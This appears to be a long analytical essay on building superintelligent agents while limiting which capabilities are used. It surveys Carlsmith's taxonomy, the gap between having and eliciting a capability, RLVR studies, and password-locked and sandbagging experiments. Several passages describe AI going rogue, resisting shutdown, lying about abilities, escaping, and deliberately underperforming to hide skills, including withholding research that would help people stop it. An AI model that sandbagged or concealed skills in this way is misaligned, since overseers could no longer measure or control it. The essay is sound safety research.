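# Building superintelligent AI agents without fully eliciting their capabilities

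## The strategy and the terms it rests on

Several companies are trying to build AI agents far more capable than any human expert, and many researchers worry that people would not be able to control such agents. One response is to build them but use only some of their capabilities. Suppose a laboratory has an agent that could run a company or design new technology, but gives it only theorems to prove. The agent runs in a sealed computing environment, where it receives a mathematical statement and returns a proof. A simple program checks every step before anyone relies on the proof. The laboratory gets some very good mathematics this way, but this agent does not run a company or design technology for it.

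In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an arrangement like this "handling" the alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of getting the benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control of it. He distinguishes handling the problem from avoiding it, where nobody builds superintelligent agents, and from solving it, where people learn to draw out the agents' main benefits safely. Mathematical research is his example of a job that people might safely give a superintelligent agent even when they could not safely give it most others.

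### The basic terms

An AI is superintelligent, in Carlsmith's sense, if it is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible (it isn't in noughts and crosses). It does not have to be as intelligent as physics permits. Carlsmith argues that companies and countries don't meet this definition, even though they do things that no individual could. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk: if Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best single player.

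To count as an agent, a system must also make and carry out coherent plans using a sophisticated model of the world, and at least some of its aims must concern fairly distant consequences. A superb translation program need not be an agent, but the laboratory's theorem prover is one. The definition depends on how a system can plan and what it pursues, which a narrow job does not by itself change.

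Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist shutdown, lie about its abilities, tamper with its own training or try to escape from the computers that hold it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which this behaviour spreads so far, with so little correction, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. This could happen without the AIs conspiring, since many systems with different aims could push humans out bit by bit. Power that people hand over willingly does not count. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue, however terrible the invasion, but it would have if it ignored instructions or refused to give back control of the army.

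People could lose control of AIs after handing over companies, courts and armies to them, or when they have handed over almost nothing. As an example of the second case, Carlsmith describes an AI that staff in a high-security laboratory are only testing, not using, and that still escapes and takes over. So an idle agent is not safe by definition, and whether idleness helps, and how much, is a substantive question.

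A capability here is something a system could do under suitable conditions, though researchers disagree about which conditions count. Elicitation means getting the system to use a capability it has, in the way its users want, through instructions, tools, computing time or further training. For Carlsmith, this requires getting the performance the agent would give if it were trying its hardest to do the task as its users wished. In an example from his 2024 notes, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an AI might be capable of helping with AI safety research, but the people who run it cannot get it to help. Its ability to do that research would then be an unelicited capability.

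### Failing, avoiding, handling, solving

Carlsmith builds his taxonomy on two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means only avoiding a loss of control, so it does not include preventing criminals or governments from misusing AI. Benefits means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, where "main" allows for some delay and expense, and "access" means only that some people are in a position to get them. If people could have used AI to cure cancer but did not, they still had access. The two goals conflict because pursuing Benefits can lead to a loss of control.

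| Outcome | Do people keep control? | Have they built superintelligent agents? | Can they safely elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities? | Are the main benefits within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | No | Not decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive |
| Avoiding | Yes | No | Does not arise | Perhaps |
| Handling | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Solving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "perhaps" in the last column reflects Carlsmith's distinction between "victory", which achieves both goals, and "costly non-failure", which achieves Safety alone. Solving the problem always counts as victory, because he treats safe elicitation as a form of access. Avoiding or handling it can lead to either outcome. He counted the world of 2025 as avoiding the problem without the benefits, and he would accept costly non-failure again if the alternative were losing control.

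Handling is an outcome that includes staying safe, so a laboratory that restricts its agent to proving theorems has still failed if the agent escapes, however strict the rules were. The laboratory's rule is better described as a use limit, a deliberate restriction on what people ask, equip or permit an already built agent to do. (Carlsmith's broader term "capability restraint" also covers holding back the development of AI.) Whether use limits lead to handling or to failing does not follow from the definitions.

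The difference between handling the problem and solving it is how much people can safely get the agent to do, which doesn't directly depend on the agent's values. Carlsmith allows that people might solve the problem with agents that do not share human values at all, if they control the agents well enough and still get the work they want.

### How the definition changed

Carlsmith defined these terms differently in the 2024 notes, where "handled" covered every case in which people built superintelligent agents and avoided a bad AI takeover, whether or not they got much out of the agents afterwards. Solving was a special case of handling that also required people to reach the main benefits without major loss, and to become able to elicit a significant portion of those benefits from the dangerous agents themselves. Carlsmith motivated this last condition with an odd scenario in which people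 build the agents, keep them in a secure box and get the benefits by other means. Nothing has gone wrong in that scenario, but "solved" seems like the wrong word for it, so he classed it as only handled. By 2025 the two categories no longer overlapped, and "handled" covered cases in which people keep control of their agents without learning to safely elicit the agents' best capabilities.

The requirement for solving the problem also seems to have changed, from "some significant portion" of the benefits to the agents' main beneficial capabilities. If superhuman mathematics is a significant portion of what superintelligence has to offer, and other systems supply the rest, then the theorem laboratory has arguably solved the problem under the 2024 wording but only handled it under the 2025 wording. The later wording looks more useful because it distinguishes a laboratory that can trust its agent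 with one kind of question from one that can use all of its agent's capabilities.

### Cannot, or choose not to

"Not eliciting" a capability can mean either that people can't elicit it safely or that they can but choose not to.

Read strictly, the 2025 essay says that people handle the problem if they do not become able to elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities safely. Carlsmith's introduction to the same series describes handling more broadly, as using the agents in more restricted ways and looking elsewhere for the benefits that their full capabilities would unlock. That description also fits a laboratory that could safely elicit those capabilities but chooses not to. Under the stricter wording, a laboratory that has learned to do this but still restricts its agent to work on theorems has solved the problem, because it has access to the benefits even though it doesn't use the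 solution.

A laboratory might leave some of an agent's capabilities unelicited because Safety only means that the agent never goes rogue. Such an agent might still design a weapon for whoever asks, so a laboratory that doesn't fear the agent could still be very worried about its customers or its own managers. There may also be a moral reason to hold back. Carlsmith thinks that superintelligent agents may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, and someone who agreed might hesitate to put one to work on everything it can do.

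A laboratory's inability to elicit capabilities safely also has different causes. An agent may hold back, producing mediocre safety research when it could do far better. Or it may do excellent work, but only if people give it money, network access and authority that it could use for its own ends. In that case the laboratory can get the performance, but not safely. Carlsmith's phrase "safely elicit" covers both problems, but they call for quite different remedies.

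The most common situation will probably be less clear than any of these, with people holding back because they cannot tell whether wider use would be safe. Carlsmith's 2024 notes do not require verification for the problem to count as solved. The agent has to be safe and useful, but nobody has to know that it is. A laboratory could therefore solve the problem and, for lack of evidence, still act as though it had not. This definition of success is reasonable, but it is not much help to the people who have to decide what to ask the agent to do next. A laboratory with no good evidence that it can safely widen the agent's work has nearly the same reasons for caution as one that truly cannot, so it makes sense to group them together.

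The distinction changes the purpose of a limit. If the laboratory can elicit more capability but has chosen not to, it can relax the limit in an emergency with consequences it roughly understands. If it can't elicit more, relaxing the limit might cause it to lose control of the agent, and people will be most tempted to relax it in an emergency.

### Getting the benefits from elsewhere

Under handling, the laboratory could still get the benefits it does not seek from its agent. It could keep the agent on theorems and have someone or something else run the company and develop the new technology. Carlsmith's candidates include AIs that are not agents, agents with very uneven abilities, agents that care only about the short term, and large numbers of fast agents that are only somewhat better than people. He also lists enhanced human minds, whether through brain-computer interfaces, biological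 changes or detailed emulations of human brains running on computers, and, in principle, cognitively enhanced animals. He concedes that these routes may be slower or more expensive.

In the 2024 notes he was fairly hopeful about the fast, somewhat-smarter-than-human agents, and thought it plausible that they could give people access to a great many of the benefits at notably lower risk. But if other workers can do nearly everything, the case for handling has to explain what the superintelligent agent is for. *Oracle*, an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, raises a similar doubt. It says that people might manage to build a system that safely reports which statements are provable in set theory, but that there is no apparent way to save the world with one. There are two decent replies. The agent's permitted tasks might include a few important ones that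 no other worker can do, such as providing some of the "transition benefits" that help people manage the arrival of advanced AI. Or somebody might already have built the agent for other reasons, in which case the question is what to do with it.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is older than Carlsmith's name for it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) discussed "stunting", which means limiting an AI's faculties or its information, for instance by running it on slow hardware with little memory. He argued that a lightly stunted AI might find a way to make itself more intelligent, while a heavily stunted one is just more dumb software, and some other system would set off the intelligence explosion a little later. He also doubted that restricting an AI to data from a single field would be safe, because a superintelligence that had seen only peptide chemistry might infer a good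 deal about human science, instruments and brains from what the data included and left out. Stunting makes a system less able, whereas handling can leave its abilities intact but unused, so the closer precedent is Bostrom's "oracle", a system that only answers questions. He imagined a mathematics oracle that takes questions in a formal language and immediately solves almost any problem the whole profession could have solved in a century. He also pointed out that a "genie", an AI that carries out commands, would act as an oracle if people only ever commanded it to answer questions, which is effectively a use limit. He thought even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. He had less faith in "tool-AI", a system without goals of its own, because a search powerful enough to replace an agent might begin to plan like one. In that case,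 he preferred that designers build an agent deliberately, with goals they can inspect.

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned whether anybody needs a superintelligent agent. It described advanced AI as a growing body of services, including the service of developing new services, which could together reach superintelligent level. Agents would be one class of product among many, with no special role in driving progress. Kaj Sotala's Alignment Forum entry on AI services (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superintelligent translation would qualify, even though it takes a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. Drexler wanted to bound the task and was content to let the system know a great deal, whereas training an AI only on chemistry limits what it knows. In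 Carlsmith's terms, Drexler's proposal is mainly a way of avoiding the problem, but it also matters to handling it, since such services are an obvious way to get work done that people decline to give their agents. Drexler did not claim that services remove the danger, and he warned that they could make dangerous agents easier to build. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, though language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. AI companies have turned much more heavily to agents since then.

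### Why Carlsmith works on solving instead

Carlsmith raises handling as an option but focuses his own work on solving. He thinks people may build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if avoiding them would have been wiser, and he wants to prepare for that. This is a good reason not to count on avoidance, but a weaker reason to pass over handling, which also starts from agents that already exist. His more relevant argument is that the techniques for solving also apply to handling, because much of what would keep an agent from going rogue while it does all kinds of work should also help while it does only one kind. He adds that attacking an especially hard version of the problem can help us understand how hard it is, and he admits that his focus risks neglecting the other options.

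The carry-over argument seems right but incomplete. A person who works only on solving has little reason to ask which jobs suit an agent that nobody trusts, or how to stop its owners from giving it more jobs. In the 2024 notes, Carlsmith raises the related worry that handling without the main benefits may not last if people need those benefits to keep their situation safe. Katja Grace had made much the same complaint about stunting and confinement in *Superintelligence 13* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book. She wrote that they seem to stall a superintelligence, so a less careful group can overtake the careful one with an unrestricted AI. She allowed that this might be too pessimistic, since a restricted AI could be almost as useful as an unrestricted one that shared its owners' goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable position.

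## How a capability can be present in a model and not elicited

A laboratory that leaves some of its agent's capabilities unused needs some idea of what those capabilities are. The agent's record isn't enough, because it only shows what the agent did when asked in a particular way. Language models often fail at a task and then succeed when somebody rewords the request or lets them take notes. Researchers mean several different things when they say that such a model could do the task all along. Nobody has a superintelligent agent to test, so the evidence comes from weaker systems, many of them small open models that university groups can afford to train.

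### What it takes to have a capability

Carlsmith's 2024 notes mention several tests for whether a model has a capability. One is whether some input would get the model to do the task. Carlsmith thinks machine-learning researchers often use this test, or perhaps one that asks whether the model would do the task after a small amount of further training. Another test is whether the model would do the task if it tried. He also suggests looking for the relevant circuits inside the model, but does not develop the idea.

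The prompt test is too easy to pass. A program that picks words at random has a tiny chance of writing a proof of any theorem, but that doesn't mean it is capable of proving theorems. A prompt can also give the answer away. If a user tells a model to reply "Canberra" whatever comes next, and then asks for the capital of Australia, the correct reply is not evidence that the model knows geography. A sensible version of the test must require the model to succeed reliably and not by accident.

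The trying test draws on a view some philosophers have held since the early twentieth century, that a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to choose or try to. It isn't clear that a language model tries to do anything, but a less demanding definition of trying avoids that question. It counts a model as trying to add when addition is the best explanation of its output. We can check this by changing the question. The answer should change if we change one of the numbers, and stay the same if we write "plus" instead of using the symbol. The model is then able to add if, under some suitable prompt and settings, it reliably gets sums right whenever it is trying in this sense.

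This account fits what happens when companies train chatbots to refuse requests for hate speech. A clever prompt or a little retraining can often undo the refusals, so the training seems to change mostly how often the model attempts the task, and much less how well it would perform. The account is harder to apply to a model that would never attempt the task under any circumstances. Such a model might still succeed if it tried, but it is strange to insist that it can do the task.

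The fine-tuning test has a different weakness because further training changes the model. If the fine-tuned model succeeds, that is only indirect evidence that the original model had the capability. Fine-tuning that used a tiny fraction of the original computing power probably did not teach the skill from scratch, but fine-tuning that used half as much as the original training may well have. There is no natural cutoff between these cases, so it is often more useful to ask how much computing power it would take to elicit a capability than whether the model already has it.

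The tests give different results for an agent that doesn't want to help. Suppose the theorem laboratory asks its agent to design a turbine. The agent knows how to design an excellent one but prefers that its owners not have it, so it returns something mediocre however they phrase the request. The agent passes the trying test but fails the prompt test, at least for any prompt its owners could write. It could pass or fail the fine-tuning test, depending on how it responds to the training. By contrast, an ordinary language model that has never seen some obscure language may translate it tolerably if the prompt includes a grammar and a dictionary, so it passes the prompt test. But it would learn little from fine-tuning on a dozen sentences, and if a user simply asks for a translation, it tries and fails.

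Carlsmith prefers the trying test for superintelligent agents, which by definition compare plans and choose among them, but he is wary of applying it to current language models. In his framework, people elicit a capability when the agent's favourite option is to do the task the way they want, even if it prefers that option for its own reasons. In his example, an agent that already wants to make apples is satisfactory as long as people want apples, but not if they want oranges instead. Similarly, an agent that proves theorems only because it enjoys it would look fully cooperative on that task, but its success there would be little evidence about whether people could get it to produce a turbine.

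The trying test also seems like the right one for the worry that an agent might use abilities nobody asked it to use, since the agent could start trying without a prompt from its owners.

### Counting attempts

Much of the experimental work relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt nearly always looks incapable if a tester tries it once, but over 256 independent attempts it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

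| Chance per attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 8% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average score can mislead. A model that scores 1% on a hundred problems because it always solves one of them and never solves the others gains nothing from more attempts.

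The successful attempt also has to be recognised. A program can do this for a maths problem with a known answer or for code with a set of tests. For a turbine design or a piece of safety research, one good answer among 255 bad ones might be of little use if nobody can tell which it is. So pass@k indicates what a model could produce, which may be far more than its users can get from it.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or draw them out?

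Many recent gains in mathematics and programming come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, often eight, and a program checks each final answer. The training then makes the outputs that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Researchers have used pass@k to argue about whether RLVR elicits capabilities or creates them. It elicits them if it only makes the model better at reaching answers it could already have found by chance, and creates them if it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

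*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that current reinforcement learning methods elicit reasoning abilities the model already has. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the untrained "base" models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

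Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained models were finding new kinds of solution. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems. A base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a number correctly after bad reasoning, so they read the reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions. For 24 of 25, they found at least one properly reasoned solution from the base model. Luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because it is very difficult to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

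By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Training can therefore add abilities when it brings in information from outside the model.

Several groups have disputed the conclusion about reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it made. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes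 the ProRL results as sustained expansion on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, with plateaus on others.

I find the reply in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) the most illuminating about the mechanism. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem 0.3^5 of the time, or about 0.24%. If training raises its success on each step to 70%, that rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. The training has only improved steps the model could already do, but the model is now roughly seventy times as likely to solve the whole problem.

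To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems that the models were unlikely to have seen before. In one, the model adds forward and backward moves whose lengths are written in base 7, with letters for digits. In another, it combines moves of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained models only on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which the researchers defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on the problems that became solvable was about 60%. After the training, some Llama and Gemma models were noticeably worse at single operations they had previously done well.

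Wang and colleagues describe this as a new capability, but their disagreement with Yue and colleagues is partly about how many attempts to allow. In the worked example, a model with a 0.24% success rate lacks the capability by Wang's standard. The same model would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues regard that many attempts as realistic, so by their standard the model could do the problem before training.

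*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that a falling pass@256 score doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new, because the score combines gains on some problems with losses on others. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256 score, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model produces, which can stop it from solving other problems. When Chen and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training, it became able to solve some problems it had originally failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had originally solved.

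Some of those apparent gains could be luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. In a second, more persuasive experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the training could only make wrong answers less likely. The model's pass@256 score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A more refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On two other hard benchmarks, the score was about the same as the base model's.

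Guidance from a teacher can also raise pass@256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the limit of what a model can solve, gives it a teacher's guidance on examples near or beyond that limit, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. This improved both single-attempt and 256-attempt scores for models from three families, which is good evidence that a training process that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

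Studies of models' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and presents them as evidence that RLVR builds some reasoning behaviour from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed the distribution of a model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since training might create a few new features without changing how the model represents errors.

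*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, suggests that the result depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. When the model already succeeds fairly often, training mostly makes it more consistent, but on tasks near the limit of its competence, training may produce new behaviour. The survey also cites a formal argument that a common family of these methods can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is no success to reward.

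This seems about right to me, at least for the small models used in most of these experiments. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which can put much longer tasks within reach. Whether this counts as creating a capability depends partly on how often a model must succeed before we say it has the capability. None of this shows what much longer training does to a far larger model that acts in the world over weeks.

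### What an early stop leaves behind

A developer who is nervous about a model might decide to stop this training early. What that achieves depends on which account is right.

If the training mainly draws abilities out, the half-trained model already contains most of what the fully trained one would show. It fails at hard problems on most attempts, but anyone who can pay for a few hundred attempts and check the results could still get many of the solutions. The developer has made the model less reliable and should not assume that it is much less capable. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that an early stop might even leave more unelicited capability in the model. They report these scores, in per cent, for a variant of the training that puts extra weight on penalising wrong answers:

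| Passes through the training problems | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts | MinervaMath, 1 attempt | MinervaMath, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 5 | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| 20 | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |

The first five of the twenty passes produced about four-fifths of the model's total improvement on single attempts. The remaining fifteen improved single attempts a little more but reduced the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts.

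If the training creates abilities, stopping it early leaves the model without them, so an outsider can't draw them out with a better prompt. Stopping early is then closer to what Carlsmith calls capability restraint than to a limit on use. But an outsider with a copy of the model could still finish the training, and this may not take much, since Wang and colleagues got their results in 100 training steps.

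According to Wang, software can also get the long task done without more training. The model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time almost always fails the full task on its own. But suppose a program can check each step before the model moves on. With up to eight attempts per step, the model gets through any given step about 94% of the time and through all five about 74% of the time.

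Small differences in per-step reliability matter a good deal for agents, whose tasks may have hundreds of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time. A developer who stops training at 99% might reasonably describe the agent as unable to do the job, but the agent needs only a small gain in per-step reliability, and there are several ways to produce it.

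### How much a better harness can add

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's context (roughly, the information available to it as it works).

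The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the natural one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, although the same harness might suit some models better than others. The 99.9% figure is clearly closer to what Astra could do for a skilled user. A laboratory that had run only the Standard harness would have underestimated its model by at least 37 percentage points on this benchmark, and could not have discovered the mistake from the lower score alone.

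The general point was clear well before models this capable existed. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways to improve a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts, supporting software and methods of choosing among several answers. To compare them, the paper defined a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which the computing power used in the original training would have to increase to raise performance by the same amount. If a new prompting method makes a model score as well as one trained with five times the compute, its gain is five. Most of the methods surveyed had gains of more than five on the relevant benchmark, and some more than twenty. When a method involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

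They estimated these figures from published results without running new experiments, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another task. The figures are also old, and companies have since built many of the methods into their products, so a clever prompt probably won't multiply a current model's effective training by twenty. The difference in cost has probably lasted. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can try to improve a harness and keep doing so for years after the model's release.

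### Recovering a hidden skill

As far as anyone knows, the models in the harness results were not holding back. To study models that do, researchers have built some with deliberately hidden skills. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. They could also use the password to measure how well the model really performed, which testers of an ordinary model can't do.

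Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of a task often restored full performance on it. Fine-tuning on one task could also unlock skills in others, including some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. When they had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often recovered the hidden skills.

It was less dependable, though, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that recovery may be unreliable without good demonstrations. Scoring alone can fail because if the locked model never happens to produce a good answer, there is nothing to reward. This is a serious limitation for superintelligent agents, because people can demonstrate how to solve school mathematics problems but not how to design a turbine better than any they know how to make.

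*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared more recovery methods and used a way of hiding skills that is harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, better prompting revealed the hidden ability, but steering the model by altering its internal activity did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skills hidden with the stronger method. Combining recovery methods generally helped, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning where possible. A laboratory that only tries different prompts could therefore miss a capability that a modest amount of training would reveal, and so could an outside evaluator who does not have permission to retrain the model.

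*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) made the exercise adversarial. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training was again the most effective way to recover performance, and training on a single correct demonstration was enough to get full performance from the underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

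These experiments suggest that a little training can often recover hidden skills in current models, if people can train the model and show it good answers. That makes the models easier to measure, but it also makes it harder to keep a skill hidden. (Training meant to remove a capability altogether is a separate matter.) I would be cautious about extending this result to much stronger agents. Researchers used fairly light training to make these models underperform, which may be why light training could undo the effect. A superintelligent agent that held back for its own reasons could notice attempts to elicit its capabilities and plan around them.

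### Why testing can only show that the gap is at least so large

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best it could reach with better elicitation. Testers can establish a minimum size for the gap. If a model scores 40% and somebody finds a prompt that raises its score to 65%, the gap was at least 25 points. But if they look for a better method and fail, they have learned only that the methods they tried don't work.

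If a model fails n times in a row with the same prompt, testers can be about 95% confident that its success rate with that prompt is below 3/n, so 128 straight failures suggest a rate below about 2.3%. Testers can't calculate a similar limit for prompts, tools and training methods that nobody has tried, because they can't draw a random sample from all the ways of using a model. People might invent the best method two years after the test.

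A benchmark's maximum score limits the gap between what a model scores and what it could score on that benchmark. Astra has almost no room left to improve on ARC-AGI-3, but this is little evidence of how well it would do on harder tasks. A high score is a reliable minimum for a model's ability only if the model earned it legitimately, since a model that has memorised the test answers may do much worse on new questions.

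People become more confident that they have found a model's limit when a variety of methods stop producing improvements. If better prompts, more attempts, new tools and fine-tuning all leave a model at around 70%, it is reasonable to suspect that it can't do much better. This reasoning works best when the methods would fail for different reasons. Sandbagging undermines it, because a model that is deliberately underperforming might respond to every method with the same mediocre work, even though it could do better. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) found that the leading models of the time could selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities when asked to, while performing normally on harmless ones. This doesn't show that models sandbag without being asked, but it does show that models much weaker than today's were able to.

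Sandbagging also makes a low score ambiguous, because an agent that can't do a task and one that can but is unwilling can look identical from outside. The theorem laboratory would respond quite differently to these two cases. If its agent can't design turbines, the laboratory loses nothing by forbidding requests for turbine designs. If the agent can, it has a skill that the laboratory cannot measure and a reason to conceal that skill.

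How much weight to put on this depends on why an agent would hold back. Carlsmith notes that an agent that isn't trying to take over doesn't obviously gain power by doing a job badly, so the usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power is no reason to expect it to sandbag. He adds that failing to elicit good work needn't be fatal, so people can try again and learn from their mistakes as long as they notice them. But an agent planning a takeover might well withhold particular kinds of work, such as research that would help people stop it. Test results would then be least trustworthy for the skills that affect whether people can keep control, though fairly trustworthy for most ordinary skills.

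## Whether an agent is safer when its capabilities are not elicited

The simplest argument for leaving an agent's capabilities unelicited is that it can't do harm with abilities it doesn't use. For the theorem laboratory, the argument has three steps:

1. To take over, the agent would need certain capabilities, such as breaking into computers, manipulating people and planning over months.
2. The laboratory elicits only the agent's ability to prove theorems, so the agent will not exercise the others.
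3. Therefore the agent cannot take over.

The claim about what a takeover requires is true but hard to apply, because nobody has a complete list of the necessary capabilities and many of them also have harmless uses. In his notes on *Option control* (2024), Carlsmith suspects that the ability to plan a takeover is closely tied to general planning ability, which an agent may also need for a long proof.

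The bigger problem is that an agent can use abilities the laboratory doesn't elicit, just as a locksmith hired to paint a house can still open the safe. People elicit abilities to get the work they want, but an agent can use them for reasons of its own.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluators concerned with misuse need to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit, but that failing to elicit a capability is much more worrying when the AI itself might act. For example, a criminal who cannot get a model to design a virus does not get the virus, but the model might still be able to design it.

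*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a stronger argument, the "inability argument", that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer supports this by listing capabilities that would be too dangerous and showing that the system has none of them. The theorem laboratory can say only that nobody has asked its agent to do anything besides work on theorems, which doesn't show what would happen if the agent tried to cause harm.

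### Four ways a capability can go unelicited

Whether the agent can use an unelicited capability depends on why the capability is unelicited.

An unelicited capability may be dormant, meaning that the agent would need more training before it could use it. An agent that can't hack now, but could become an excellent hacker after a few hundred steps of training, is no threat as a hacker today. This protection may not last. The laboratory might do the training for some other purpose, a thief might do it with a stolen copy, or the agent might train itself if it had enough computing power and access to its own code and parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a developer widely deploys a model without seriously attempting elicitation, somebody may later discover a technique that reveals its safeguards were too weak.

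Leaving capabilities dormant also works poorly as a safeguard for superintelligent agents, because they can't have many important skills that training hasn't yet brought out. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith notes that the definition of superintelligence rules out this kind of capability restriction. He adds that such an agent's skill at hacking or persuasion can still matter, since it may face defences provided by other AIs that are also better than people. But dormancy mainly protects people from systems that are weaker or have more uneven abilities.

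Alternatively, the agent may have the skill but lack the means to use it. It might know how to make a dangerous virus but have no biology laboratory, or it might need more computing time than its owners allow. Better tools can make even an old model much more capable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites Project Naptime, a cybersecurity project that gave an existing model a new harness. The model could then exploit 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities on its first attempt, and all of them with several attempts.

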